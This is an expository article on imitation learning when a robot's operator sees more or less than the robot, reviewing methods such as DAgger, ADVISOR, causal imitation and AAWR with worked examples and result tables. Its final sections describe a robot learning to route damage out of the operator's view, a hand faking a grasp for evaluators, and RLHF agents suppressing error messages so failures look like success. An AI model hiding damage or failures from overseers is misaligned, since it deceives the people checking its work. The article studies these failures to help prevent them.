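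An agent that learns from takeover penalties may not find the best choice either. With the shelf example's rewards of 1 point for getting past the doorway and −1 for a takeover, driving on is worth 0.8, so the robot drives on. After the operator leaves, it hits someone in 10% of passes. The operator prevented every collision during training, so the reward never included the harm a collision causes. The robot will learn to stop only if the penalty for a takeover reflects the harm that the takeover prevented.

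The result also depends on which steps the training method keeps, because $P(h\mid o_R)$ is the frequency of the hazard in the training data. If the robot learns only from takeover steps, as in HG-DAgger, all its examples from the doorway show braking, so it brakes every time. With equal numbers of takeover steps and silent steps, which Mandlekar and colleagues use, it brakes half the time and collides in 5% of passes. Engineers who choose steps to stabilise training can therefore make the robot overcautious or dangerous.

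A blocker can have better inputs than the policy, such as the colour images Saunders and colleagues gave theirs, but it helps only if those inputs show the hazard.

### More data of the same kind

After $n$ passes, the robot's estimate of the operator's braking rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9/n}$, which is 3 percentage points after 100 passes and 0.3 after 10,000. More data brings the estimate closer to 10%, and a larger neural network fits the same 10%. DAgger does not help either, because the operator's new labels at the doorway still depend on the view into the storeroom.

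Mammadov and colleagues tested this in simulation, with trained programs as teachers. In a task called Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach one particular corner. Only the teacher receives the target corner's location. The teacher always succeeded, while a learner that copied recorded actions succeeded 24% of the time and one trained with DAgger 38%. A learner trained by reinforcement learning on its own observations succeeded every time, presumably because it learned to try the corners one after another.

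DAgger did help in another task, a search through a three-dimensional room, where it raised success from 28% to 84%. Part of the loss there must have come from situations that the recorded data did not cover, the problem DAgger addresses. When the researchers repeated the training and gave the learners the teacher's observations, all the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the missing information had caused most of the failures.

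More data can still reveal that a hidden danger exists. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car cannot tell whether an ambulance is present, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. The paper calls an observation a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce that observation.

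Under this definition, one justified intervention is enough to mark a place as a blind spot, but uneventful passes never prove that it is safe, however many there are. The operator has a 90% chance of taking over at least once in 22 passes through the doorway. If the hazard were present in only 1% of passes, reaching the same chance would take about 230. A method that uses the majority label would classify the doorway as safe in both cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict blind spots, and the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts one.

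The experiments used two simple games that hid a feature from the agent. In one, a bird flies between pipes and loses 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe, but the agent cannot tell copper from steel. A program acted as the supervisor. When it corrected only serious errors, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that asked at every step scored 13. The agent with the classifier asked in 14% of steps and scored −125, which is about 58% of the way from the first score to the second.

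The type of feedback also mattered. A supervisor who demonstrated the game rarely came near the dangerous places, so corrections covered those places better than demonstrations did. When the supervisor only demonstrated and then reviewed the agent's differing choices, the agent scored −373, worse than when it never asked for feedback.

The classifier can recognise unvisited blind spots only if they resemble those already visited. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that they do, for example because emergency vehicles tend to be large. They also assume that the supervisor never objects to a safe action. A human operator who makes this mistake in 1% of passes would have a 90% chance of wrongly marking a safe place as a blind spot within 230 passes. The agent would eventually ask for help everywhere, and asking keeps it safe only if someone answers.

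### When the operator never shows the safe option

A careful person who could not see into the storeroom would probably slow down and edge past the doorway. The operator in the corridor never does this because they can see inside and don't need to. The log therefore lacks the behaviour that would suit the robot, and no weighting of the logged actions can produce it.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game called Poisoned Doors. An agent chooses one of $N$ doors. The first has a combination lock and always pays 1 point if the agent enters the right code, which never changes. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each round, pays 2 points, and the rest cost 2 points each. The teacher knows which door pays 2 and opens it at once. The learner does not know, so it learns to open one of the unlocked doors at random, for an average of

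$$-\,\frac{2\,(N-3)}{N-1}$$

points. With four doors this is about −0.67, although the learner could have earned 1 point every time by entering the code. The teacher never goes near the locked door, because it always has something better to do.

Imitating first and then improving the policy by reinforcement learning is worse here than using reinforcement learning from scratch, because the learner has to unlearn the habit it picked up from imitation and then find the code by luck. In the version Weihs and colleagues used in their experiments, the code has ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 59,049 possibilities.

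The missing behaviour is often a way of getting information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses the problem of two doors with a tiger behind one. The agent can listen before it chooses a door. A teacher who knows the tiger's location never listens, so a learner trained by that teacher picks a door at random, for an expected reward of 0.5.

In TunnelVision, one of Mammadov and colleagues' tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles, and a collision ends the attempt. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and can move sideways or backwards without turning. The learner sees only the three cells in front of it. It could cross safely by turning to look before each move, but the teacher never turns to look. The teacher always got across, while a learner that copied it succeeded 12% of the time and one trained with DAgger succeeded 15% of the time.

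If nobody demonstrates the information-gathering step, the learner needs another way to know that the step is worth taking. Most methods use a reward. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that such a reward is often unavailable, and proposes that engineers instead specify in advance a rough penalty for exploring in the important places. The agent then weighs that penalty against what it would learn, and imitates the expert directly where there is no imitation gap. This suits cases where trial and error would be dangerous, but somebody has to know where the important places are.

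### Copying only what the learner can reproduce

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, tries to imitate the teacher only where imitation can work. It trains an auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ purely to predict the teacher's actions from the learner's observations. Where the auxiliary policy predicts well, the learner evidently has the information it needs, and the main policy copies the teacher. Elsewhere the main policy learns from the reward. In each state $s$, training minimises

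$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha\, d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ measures how far the teacher's action probabilities are from those of the auxiliary policy, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls as the two move apart. If the teacher always takes one definite action $a_H$, the weight simplifies to $\pi_{\text{aux}}(a_H\mid o_R)^\alpha$.

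In Poisoned Doors with four doors, the auxiliary policy can only give each unlocked door a probability of one third. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight on imitation is then about 0.004, so the main policy learns almost entirely from the reward. At the locked door, the agent can presumably copy the code from the teacher, since the correct digits never change.

The table gives average rewards from four of the thirteen tasks. In the lava and wall tasks, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and stepping into lava ends the attempt. The maximum reward is 1. In the versions with a light switch, the grid is dark until the agent turns on the light. The teacher finds its way in the dark and never touches the switch.

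| Training | Poisoned Doors | Lava, light on | Lava, with switch | Walls, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Imitation combined with reward | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With the light on, plain imitation does nearly as well as ADVISOR, because the learner can see what it needs. When the learner first has to do something that the teacher never does, the methods other than ADVISOR fail almost completely. Weihs and colleagues tried the same number of training settings for each method, so ADVISOR's advantage is not just the result of more careful tuning.

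They then varied how much further the teacher could see than the learner. A reward lay in a random corner of a square grid, and the learner could see only a small area around itself. The learner's paths were nearly as short as possible when the teacher saw equally far, but much longer when the teacher saw only slightly further. The widest gaps did not always give the worst results, so the difference in range only roughly predicts how much worse the learner will do.

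In realistic indoor simulations, the advantage was smaller. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for training on reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the agent had to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR did better early in training, but by the end reward alone succeeded more often, in 31.6% of attempts compared with 29.9%.

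ADVISOR's weights work less well for rare dangers. In the corridor, the auxiliary policy predicts "drive on" with 90% probability. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight on imitation is about 0.59 when nobody is coming and practically zero when somebody is coming. The main policy therefore imitates the operator's driving but not the braking, and the reward has to counteract this. If the hazard occurs in only 1% of passes, the weight in the safe passes rises to 0.95.

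Weihs and colleagues note in an appendix that their measure can differ between situations that look the same to the learner, and they suggest averaging it over all such situations. In the corridor, averaging would give every pass a weight of about 0.20. They did not compare the two versions in detail.

ADVISOR also needs a reward that includes the danger, and a learner that can be allowed to experience it. The lava agents could die as often as training required, but an operator who prevents every collision keeps this experience from the robot. All the teachers in these experiments were programs, and Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method mainly on navigation.

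Simply adding imitation to reinforcement learning can make the learner perform worse. Mammadov and colleagues tested COSIL, which rewards the learner for staying close to the teacher while it also learns the task. It succeeded in 28% of attempts in Corners and never in TunnelVision, whereas reinforcement learning without a teacher solved both. *TGRL* (2023) describes a method meant to avoid such results. It trains a second policy on the reward alone, which helps to balance reward and teacher automatically. Mammadov and colleagues did not include ADVISOR or TGRL in their comparison.

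### Giving the teacher the learner's view

Another approach, Mammadov and colleagues' RAIL, keeps the teacher from using information that the learner lacks. Two neural networks convert the teacher's and the learner's observations of the same moment into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists agree. Facts that only the teacher can observe do not help the lists agree, so the networks tend to leave those facts out. The teacher then learns the task from its list alone, and the learner runs the same policy on its own list.

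In Corners, the researchers checked whether the teacher's list still revealed the target corner. A separate network guessed the corner correctly from the list only 25.4% of the time, about as often as chance. Learners trained this way succeeded every time in Corners and TunnelVision and 98% of the time in the three-dimensional room. When the researchers let the reward influence the translation networks, the teacher's private information reappeared, and success in Corners fell to 28%.

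Nobody can retrain a human operator's perception like this, but engineers can limit what the operator sees. AgiBot's Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, compared three ways of collecting demonstrations on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to use the nearer hand to pick up a block that lay outside its initial field of view, then put the block in place.

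In the first setup, the operator stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it with the correct hand. In the second, the operator had the same view as the robot but already knew where the block was, and again reached for it without looking. In the third, the operator made the robot lean over until its camera showed the block before choosing a hand. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot control model, on each set of demonstrations and ran 30 trials with each version.

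| How the operator located the block | Correct arm | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly in the room | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but knew the position | 53% | 40% |
| Searched for it with the robot's camera | 100% | 60% |

Guessing between the two arms would give 50%. Sharing the robot's view made almost no difference when the operator already knew the answer, because the choice still depended on something the robot had not recorded. The difference between 53% and 100% is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 64 percentage points. The evidence on completed tasks is weaker, because the rise from 40% to 60% is a change from 12 successes to 18, which could easily be luck.

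This manufacturer's preprint tests one control model on one task. It uses complete demonstrations, not interventions, and choosing the wrong arm put nobody in danger. The Maniformer team also writes that more data cannot make up for a missing cue. The experiment did not vary the amount of data, so the averaging proof supports that claim better. But the arm-selection result matches the proof's prediction and shows that the problem affects a large modern control model on real hardware.

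The same remedy is harder to apply to takeovers. An operator who watches the corridor only through the robot's camera produces corrections that the robot can learn from, but cannot see the person in the storeroom either, so the robot loses the operator's protection. As a compromise, the operator could keep the full view, brake when somebody is coming, and afterwards demonstrate a safe approach through the robot's camera by slowing down, turning towards the doorway and driving on once the way is clear. The robot should then treat the sudden stop as a warning about the doorway, not as an action to copy.

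## When the robot can recover what the operator knew

A delivery robot can make up for what it could not see at first by slowing down, turning its camera into the storeroom and waiting for a clear view. An observation mismatch can also be harmless without these steps if the hidden variable does not affect the outcome, or if the robot can infer it in time from another sensor or from its recent history.

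### Hidden variables that do not affect the outcome

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. In the corridor, let $X$ be the decision to brake, $Y$ the outcome, and $h$ whether someone is about to step out. One arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, because braking prevents a collision. Another runs from $h$ to $X$, because the operator brakes when someone is coming, and a third runs from $h$ to $Y$, because only a person who steps out can get hurt. Statisticians call the route $X \leftarrow h \rightarrow Y$ a back-door path, which connects the action with the outcome without passing through any effect of the action.

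Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove when a learner can match a demonstrator's results by copying. First delete every arrow that leaves $X$, so that only back-door paths still connect the action with the outcome. The learner then needs a set of observations $Z$, none of them affected by the action, for which

$$Y \perp X \mid Z$$

holds in the reduced graph. This means that once $Z$ is known, the action carries no further information about the outcome. If such a set exists, the learner can use the policy $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$, which takes each action as often as the demonstrator did for that value of $Z$. Nobody has to specify a reward. If no such set exists, no policy computed from the log will match the demonstrator in every system with that graph, though copying may still work in a particular one.

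In the corridor, nothing the camera records blocks the path through $h$, so the criterion fails. It also fails in an example where drones film cars from above a highway. The driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone footage does not show. In a simplified version with binary variables, the driver always gets a reward of 1, while a learner that perfectly copies the driver's action frequencies gets 0.5. If the tail light affects the outcome only through the driver's action, the same kind of copying succeeds.

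A hidden variable can therefore change what the operator does without causing harm. Suppose the kitchen operator steers the jar to the left of the kettle when the radio is on and to the right when it is off. The robot cannot hear the radio, but both sides are equally safe, so it loses nothing by choosing a side at random. The guarantee applies to a policy that reproduces the whole distribution of actions, not to one that averages them, which would steer the jar into the kettle.

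Giving a learner more observations can make it imitate a demonstrator less accurately. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim tested this on driving data they had altered to fit a known graph. The learner could use the speed of the car in front and whether a car on the left was braking. The car on the left reacted to the hidden tail light and to the weather. A learner that uses that car's braking therefore reacts indirectly to the weather, which affected the outcome but not the demonstrator's choice. The learner's distribution of rewards differed from the demonstrator's by 0.0018 when it used only the front car's speed and by 0.2937 when it used both observations, measured as the sum of absolute differences.

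### A car that cannot hear horns

A missing sensor matters only if the robot's other sensors don't carry the same information. Self-driving cars, for example, often have cameras but no microphones. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a human driver who looks ahead and hears horns from cars behind and to the side. In its simplified example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, and the driver acts on the horn. A car with cameras on all sides can work out when a horn would sound, so it matches the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, every policy earns a reward of 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

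A real drive involves many decisions, and an early mistake can influence a later one. Suppose the car is about to change lanes, and half the time another car is in its blind spot and honks. If the human driver hears the horn, they stay in the middle of the lane. Otherwise, they drift towards the line and then complete the change. Before that second action, any car in the blind spot comes into view of the side camera.

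In the log, the driver's second action can be predicted perfectly from either the car's position in the lane or the side camera's image. A learner that relies on position cannot hear the horn, so it drifts at random in half of its attempts. It completes the lane change whenever it has drifted, and hits the other car in a quarter of all attempts. A learner that relies on the side camera also drifts at random, but it turns back when it sees the other car.

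The sequential criterion accounts for this difference. It checks the actions from last to first, treating the learner as already in control of all later actions. An action passes if the learner's observations block its back-door paths, as before, or if later actions cancel its influence on the outcome. The drift fails the first test, but passes the second if the learner decides whether to change lanes from the side camera alone. If the other car comes into view too late, or the drift itself can cause a collision, the drift fails both tests.

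Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is necessary and sufficient, and give an efficient algorithm for choosing the observations. They also sampled 10,000 random models for each of several graphs. In a graph where a later action could repair an earlier mistake, learners that followed the criterion differed from the demonstrator by 0.04% on average, while learners that used every available observation differed by 0.26%. A wrong choice of observations therefore made little difference in a typical random model, although in the worst cases it can lose half the reward. The criterion determines whether copying is reliable, but doesn't measure how much is lost when it isn't.

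Someone also has to draw the graph. An engineer who has never thought about people in the storeroom will leave them out of it, and a dangerous policy will then satisfy the criterion.

### Finding the peg by touching it

*IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a second sensor to takeovers. A simulated arm has to put a nut on a peg, but its estimate of the peg's position is wrong by several centimetres. The operator sees where the peg really is and steers there after the arm misses. According to the paper, the robot can learn from this correction only if some part of its observations during the takeover explains what the operator does. The simulation therefore gives the robot the peg's true position as soon as the nut touches the peg, as a stand-in for a force or touch sensor.

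IntervenGen turns 10 human interventions into 1,000 artificial ones. For each new arrangement of objects, it runs the robot's policy until the robot makes a mistake. It then adapts a recorded recovery to the new positions, much as MimicGen does with demonstrations, and keeps only the successful attempts. The table gives success rates over 50 trials for robots that all received the extra information on contact.

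| Training data | Nut on peg | Two-part assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations, without position errors | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Original demonstrations and 10 human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Only 1,000 generated full demonstrations, with position errors | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| Original demonstrations and 1,000 generated interventions | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The full demonstrations with position errors gave much lower success rates than the generated interventions, because the operator knew where the peg was, went straight to it, and so never showed what to do after a miss. When contact revealed only where the parts had touched, or only the direction of the correct position, success on the first two tasks was still 90% and 66%. The trained robot also grasped a real block in 9 of 10 trials, while a robot trained on generated demonstrations did so in 5 of 10.

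These rates are somewhat inflated because Hoque and colleagues report the best of many saved versions of each policy. All the interventions came from one operator. Every robot in the main comparison received some information on contact, so the experiment does not show how badly the method would fail if its central condition did not hold.

The robot learns where the peg is by first missing it. That is acceptable when it is placing a nut, but a robot in the corridor can't wait until it hits someone to detect that they have stepped out.

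### When the history contains the operator's own actions

Some hidden variables stay the same for a whole trip, which gives the robot time to work them out. Suppose the hospital's floor is freshly waxed on three days in ten. The operator knows this and drives slowly on those days. The robot's camera cannot distinguish wax from a dry floor, but its wheels sometimes slip on wax. If the robot drives by itself, it should update its estimate of the hidden variable $h$ as

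$$P(h \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_i P(o_{i+1}\mid o_i,a_i,h),$$

where each factor measures how well $h$ explains what happened after an action. In a log of the operator's driving, the actions are evidence too, because the operator chose them with knowledge of $h$. The correct formula for the log therefore has an additional factor, $\pi_H(a_i\mid o_i,h)$, for every step.

A policy trained on the log learns to use this evidence. If the operator was driving slowly a moment ago, the floor must be waxed, so slipping wheels add no information. When the robot later drives alone, it starts slowly in 30% of trips, the operator's average, and then treats its own random choice as evidence about the floor. If the floor is waxed, the robot still starts fast 70% of the time, and it may then drive fast all the way. It doesn't learn from the log to slow down after a slip at high speed, because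 the operator never drove fast on wax.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) review work on this error, which researchers call causal delusion. They describe a 2022 study in which Swamy and colleagues consider an expert who knows a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode. Swamy and colleagues propose training on the learner's own behaviour, with an expert who can answer questions during training, a simulator, or both.

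DAgger shows why this helps. The robot drives and the operator only labels what it should have done, so the robot's past actions carry no information about the wax. The slips are then the only part of the history that predicts the labels. If the wheels slip in half of the metres driven on wax and never on a dry floor, the probability of wax falls from 30% to 5% after three metres without a slip, and to about 1% after five.

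A performance guarantee for such a learner must assume that the history reveals the hidden variable early enough, and that the robot can recover from any mistakes it makes before then. In the bound by Ross and colleagues, one wrong action increases the total loss by at most $u$. The increase is small if the robot skids in an empty corridor and large if it skids into a patient. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* notes that Swamy and colleagues also assume that the learner needs no new exploratory behaviour, so ordinary driving has to reveal the wax without any special test of the brakes. History would not help at the storeroom doorway, where each pass is independent of the last.

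Takeovers combine recorded driving and DAgger. Until the operator takes control, the history contains the robot's actions, but from the second step of the takeover it also contains the operator's. In a takeover of 50 steps, 49 follow one of the operator's commands. A policy that receives recent commands as input can again learn to continue whatever it was doing. Engineers can withhold those commands from the policy, but the robot's speed may still reveal them.

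### Copying the last command

A policy can learn to repeat its previous command even if the robot sees everything the operator sees. Suppose a person walks into the camera's view, and the operator brakes for two seconds. At 10 commands per second, that is 20 braking commands in a row. In a log of 1,000 commands with five such stops, a policy that always repeats the previous command is wrong only 10 times, once at the start and once at the end of each stop. This policy is 99% accurate on the log, but a robot that follows it and starts out driving will never brake.

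This is an example of causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues described in 2019. According to Shao and colleagues, it occurs when the expert's actions are correlated with features of earlier states that did not cause those actions. Kumor and colleagues describe de Haan and colleagues' work as a case where the expert and learner observe the same things but the causal graph is unknown. In the example, the rules "brake if someone is in view" and "repeat the last command" both fit the log, so the learner cannot easily tell which one the operator followed.

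Adding more recordings of the same kind leaves the repeating policy at 99%. An intervention can separate the rules. If the robot keeps driving while someone is in view and the operator takes over, the operator's first command contradicts the repeating rule. Engineers can also create this test without waiting for it to happen on the floor. They can show the operator an image with a person in it, state that the robot's last command was to drive, and ask what it should do next. A few questions about cases where the rules disagree are more useful than hours of uneventful driving.

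Sometimes an expert isn't available for questions, and neither the expert nor the learner observes what disturbs the log. Imagine a worn joystick that occasionally pulls a drone to the left for a second. The recorded command is the operator's intended command plus this pull:

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t,u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t ,$$

where $s_t$ is what the learner observes, $u^o_t$ is what only the operator knows and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is the pull. The pull also moves the drone, so the drone's recent path predicts it, and a policy that fits the log will imitate a broken joystick.

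Shao and colleagues' method, DML-IL, uses older history to remove this error. If the pull always lasts fewer than $k$ steps, history at least $k$ steps old cannot predict the current pull. The method first learns to predict the present situation and command from that older history. It then fits the policy to these predictions, in which the pull averages out to zero. It needs only recorded demonstrations, and in simulation it did better than earlier causal imitation methods. But engineers have to know roughly how long the pull lasts, and the older history becomes less informative as $k$ grows. The policy also still learns the operator's average action given the history, so the robot would brake too weakly at the storeroom doorway.

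### Teachers that stay imitable

When neither the current observation nor the history contains the missing fact, the robot has to do something to find out or avoid needing it. A teacher with better information normally has no reason to demonstrate this. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, therefore train the teacher and the student together and change the teacher's reward to

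$$r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher loses reward wherever the student cannot predict its actions. Another network estimates the student's actions from the teacher's observations, which saves computing time because the simulator does not have to render a camera image at every step.

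In a maze, the student could not distinguish lava from a safe path. An ordinary teacher took the path, and the student could not follow. With the penalty, the teacher took a longer route around the maze, which the student was able to copy. In a drone simulation, the teacher received the positions of obstacles directly but learned to point the camera forward so that the student could see them. In a drawer-opening task, the teacher learned to keep the robot's arm from blocking the camera's view. Messikommer and colleagues report that the students succeeded more often in all three environments.

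The method works less well for rare dangers. In the corridor, the student brakes in 10% of passes. The teacher's penalty is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, when someone is coming and about 0.11 otherwise, for an average of 0.33. The teacher would avoid this penalty by slowing down on every pass. But if the hazard occurs in one pass out of 1,000, the average penalty is only 0.008, so the teacher has little reason to change its behaviour, however serious a collision would be.

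### Paying for information without a reward signal

People who pick fruit judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera would do better to turn a fruit it is unsure about and look at the other side, but human pickers never need to do this, so they don't demonstrate it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* uses this example to motivate a method that learns such behaviour without observing any rewards.

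The method, called BIG, first infers the expert's goal from the demonstrations. It then adds the engineers' rough estimate of the penalty for gathering information and uses a simulator to find the policy with the best expected result, given the agent's remaining uncertainty.

In one version of the two-door problem, the agent gains 10 points for finding gold, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. An agent that copies the expert's choice of doors without knowing where the gold is scores −45 on average, before discounting. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens once scores 9. If listening is right only 85% of the time, opening a door after one sound is worth −6.5 on average, but opening one after two sounds that agree is worth about 6.7, so the agent should listen again before it opens a door.

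The assumed penalty for listening determines how careful the agent is. In the experiments, agents with a low penalty listened longer and found the gold more often. They never opened a door when the penalty was too low, and they guessed when it was too high. Several settings between these extremes worked well in a larger maze, so the engineers' estimate did not have to be exact.

The inference also has to include the hidden variable. In one test, the expert usually had to pass through an unpleasant state because the better route was closed. A learner that ignored the closure misread the expert's aim and later performed worse. BIG avoided this error, but the simulations were small, and the researchers gave it an exact way to update its beliefs about the hidden variable and knew in advance where exploration was safe.

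### Extra sensors during training

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, teach robots to search by giving the training program more information than the policy. Their method, AAWR, trains a policy that sees only the robot's normal observations. A separate network, the critic, also receives data from extra sensors and estimates how good each action was. For each recorded action $a$, training maximises

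$$\exp\!\big(A(s,z,a)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid z),$$

where $z$ summarises what the policy has observed, $s$ includes the extra information, and $A$ is how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that situation. With $\beta=0.5$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 has a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of 0.37. The robot copies both, but it copies the good action much more strongly.

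Suppose a toy is hidden on the left of a shelf, and the robot turns its wrist camera left. The critic has access to the toy's location, so it can rate the turn as useful before the toy comes into view, and nobody has to demonstrate an ideal search. Hu and colleagues point out that such demonstrations are awkward for people, who would have to steer the arm while looking only through its wrist camera. AgiBot's operators did search through the robot's camera, so people can do it, at least in a simple task.

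In a simulated search task, AAWR learned to scan the workspace and succeeded every time. A student that copied a better-informed teacher levelled off at 80% success because it went to the middle and missed objects in the corners. On a real arm that received only its joint positions and the object's starting position, AAWR picked up the object in 89% of trials after some practice. The same algorithm without extra sensors succeeded in 55%, and plain copying in 41%.

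Hu and colleagues also combined AAWR with π0, a general-purpose robot control model. AAWR searched for a toy among shelves and cabinets, and π0 took over to grasp it. Across four tasks, the combination succeeded in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with 15% to 20% when the search policy only copied demonstrations. A hand-programmed search of every hiding place succeeded in 22% to 45% of trials, but took about three to seven times as many steps.

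Part of AAWR's advantage comes from easier training, since it also beat the version without extra sensors when the object was always in view and the robot didn't have to search. The experiments measured whether the robot found and grasped objects, not whether it avoided accidents.

The approach could still help in the corridor. Engineers could install a temporary camera in the storeroom and use it to identify passes where the robot approached too fast while someone was coming. If they penalise those near misses, the critic can learn about the danger even though the operator prevents every collision. The robot could then learn to slow down and look, and would not need the camera after training.

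### What each remedy needs from people

| Remedy | What engineers have to provide | Can a person be the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal criterion | A correct causal graph | Yes |
| Training on the learner's own history | An expert who answers during training, or a simulator | Yes, if the questions are easy to answer |
| DML-IL | Demonstrations and an estimate of how long disturbances last | Yes |
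| IntervenGen | A sensor that explains the recovery, and object positions while generating data | Yes |
| Student-informed teacher | A teacher that can train together with the student | No |
| BIG | A simulator, safe places to explore and a cost for exploring | Yes, for the demonstrations |
| AAWR | A reward and extra sensors during training | Yes, even if the demonstrations are poor |

The student-informed method needs a programmed teacher because it repeatedly adjusts the teacher's network. A human operator could receive a warning instead. Gandhi and colleagues used an indicator to show people when their actions conflicted with earlier demonstrations. The same indicator could turn red when the robot cannot predict the operator's actions from its own observations. The operator could then turn the camera or choose a route that the robot can follow. But in an emergency, the operator should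 ignore the indicator and stop the robot, even if the robot cannot learn why.

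## When the operator sees less than the robot's sensors record

When the robot's sensors record a danger that the operator does not notice, the log contains no intervention, and many training methods treat the lack of intervention as approval. An emergency stop made for a reason the sensors did not record at least leaves a takeover in the log.

Operators may miss what the robot's sensors record because the arm blocks their view or their camera covers only part of the workspace. An operator with a joystick may not feel how hard the gripper is pressing. If the video lags by half a second, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second is already 5 centimetres past the position the operator is approving.

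The robot can learn precisely when an operator who sees less than its sensors record will step in, because everything the operator reacts to also appears in the robot's own data. There is therefore no imitation gap, but the robot also learns the operator's blind spots.

### Fewer takeovers, more damage

Suppose a robot arm can fetch glassware by two routes. Route A runs in front of a shelf, in full view of the operator's camera. Route B runs behind the shelf, where the camera shows very little. A force sensor in the arm's wrist registers every impact on either route. The operator takes over whenever they notice damage, to keep it from getting worse.

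| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with damage | 5% | 20% |
| Share of the damage that the operator notices | 100% | 10% |
| Runs with a takeover | 5% | 2% |
| Runs with damage and no takeover | 0% | 18% |

If the robot loses 1 point for each takeover, it averages −0.05 points per run on route A and −0.02 on route B. The robot therefore learns to use route B, which causes four times as much damage. A reward for delivering the glassware doesn't change this if a run with a broken glass still counts as a delivery.

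Write $q$ for the share of runs with damage and $v$ for the share of that damage the operator notices. The robot prefers route B whenever

$$q_B\,v_B < q_A\,v_A .$$

At these damage rates, the robot would prefer route A only if the operator noticed more than a quarter of the damage on route B. Even if engineers halved route A's damage rate to 2.5%, the robot would still prefer route B because it would have fewer takeovers there.

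The other training methods also fail. Suppose the contact force rises before anything breaks. A blocker trained on this log learns that a high force always leads to a takeover on route A, but only one time in ten on route B. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops the arm on route A but not on route B. A method that also copies silent steps, such as that of Mandlekar and colleagues, trains the robot to repeat most of its damaging movements behind the shelf.

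Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that has led to fewer penalties, and hiding half of the damage lowers the penalty as much as preventing half of it. The robot can therefore learn to hide damage without a model of the operator or a plan to deceive them. An arm, for example, could learn to hold its elbow between the camera and the gripper.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a real case that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Because of the camera angle, they sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. These evaluators were judging recordings, not taking control, but a camera angle could mislead an operator in the same way.

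### Feedback based on a partial view

The fullest theory of this problem comes from work on language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two examples of behaviour. A program works out a reward that explains their choices, and the model then learns to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of the behaviour they judge.

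In their model, a person who observes $o$ forms a belief $B$ about what really happened and estimates the total reward $G$ from it. The person prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_B[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}_B[G\mid o']\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the option they think is better. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything. If each course of events $s$ always produces the same observation $O(s)$, the program therefore learns the apparent reward

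$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_B[G\mid O(s)]$$

in place of the true reward $G(s)$. The trained agent maximises how good its behaviour looks.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails. When the log shows only the driver, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped CUDA or hid a failure. In the table, the installation is assumed to work half the time, and the person is assumed to consider both explanations equally likely.

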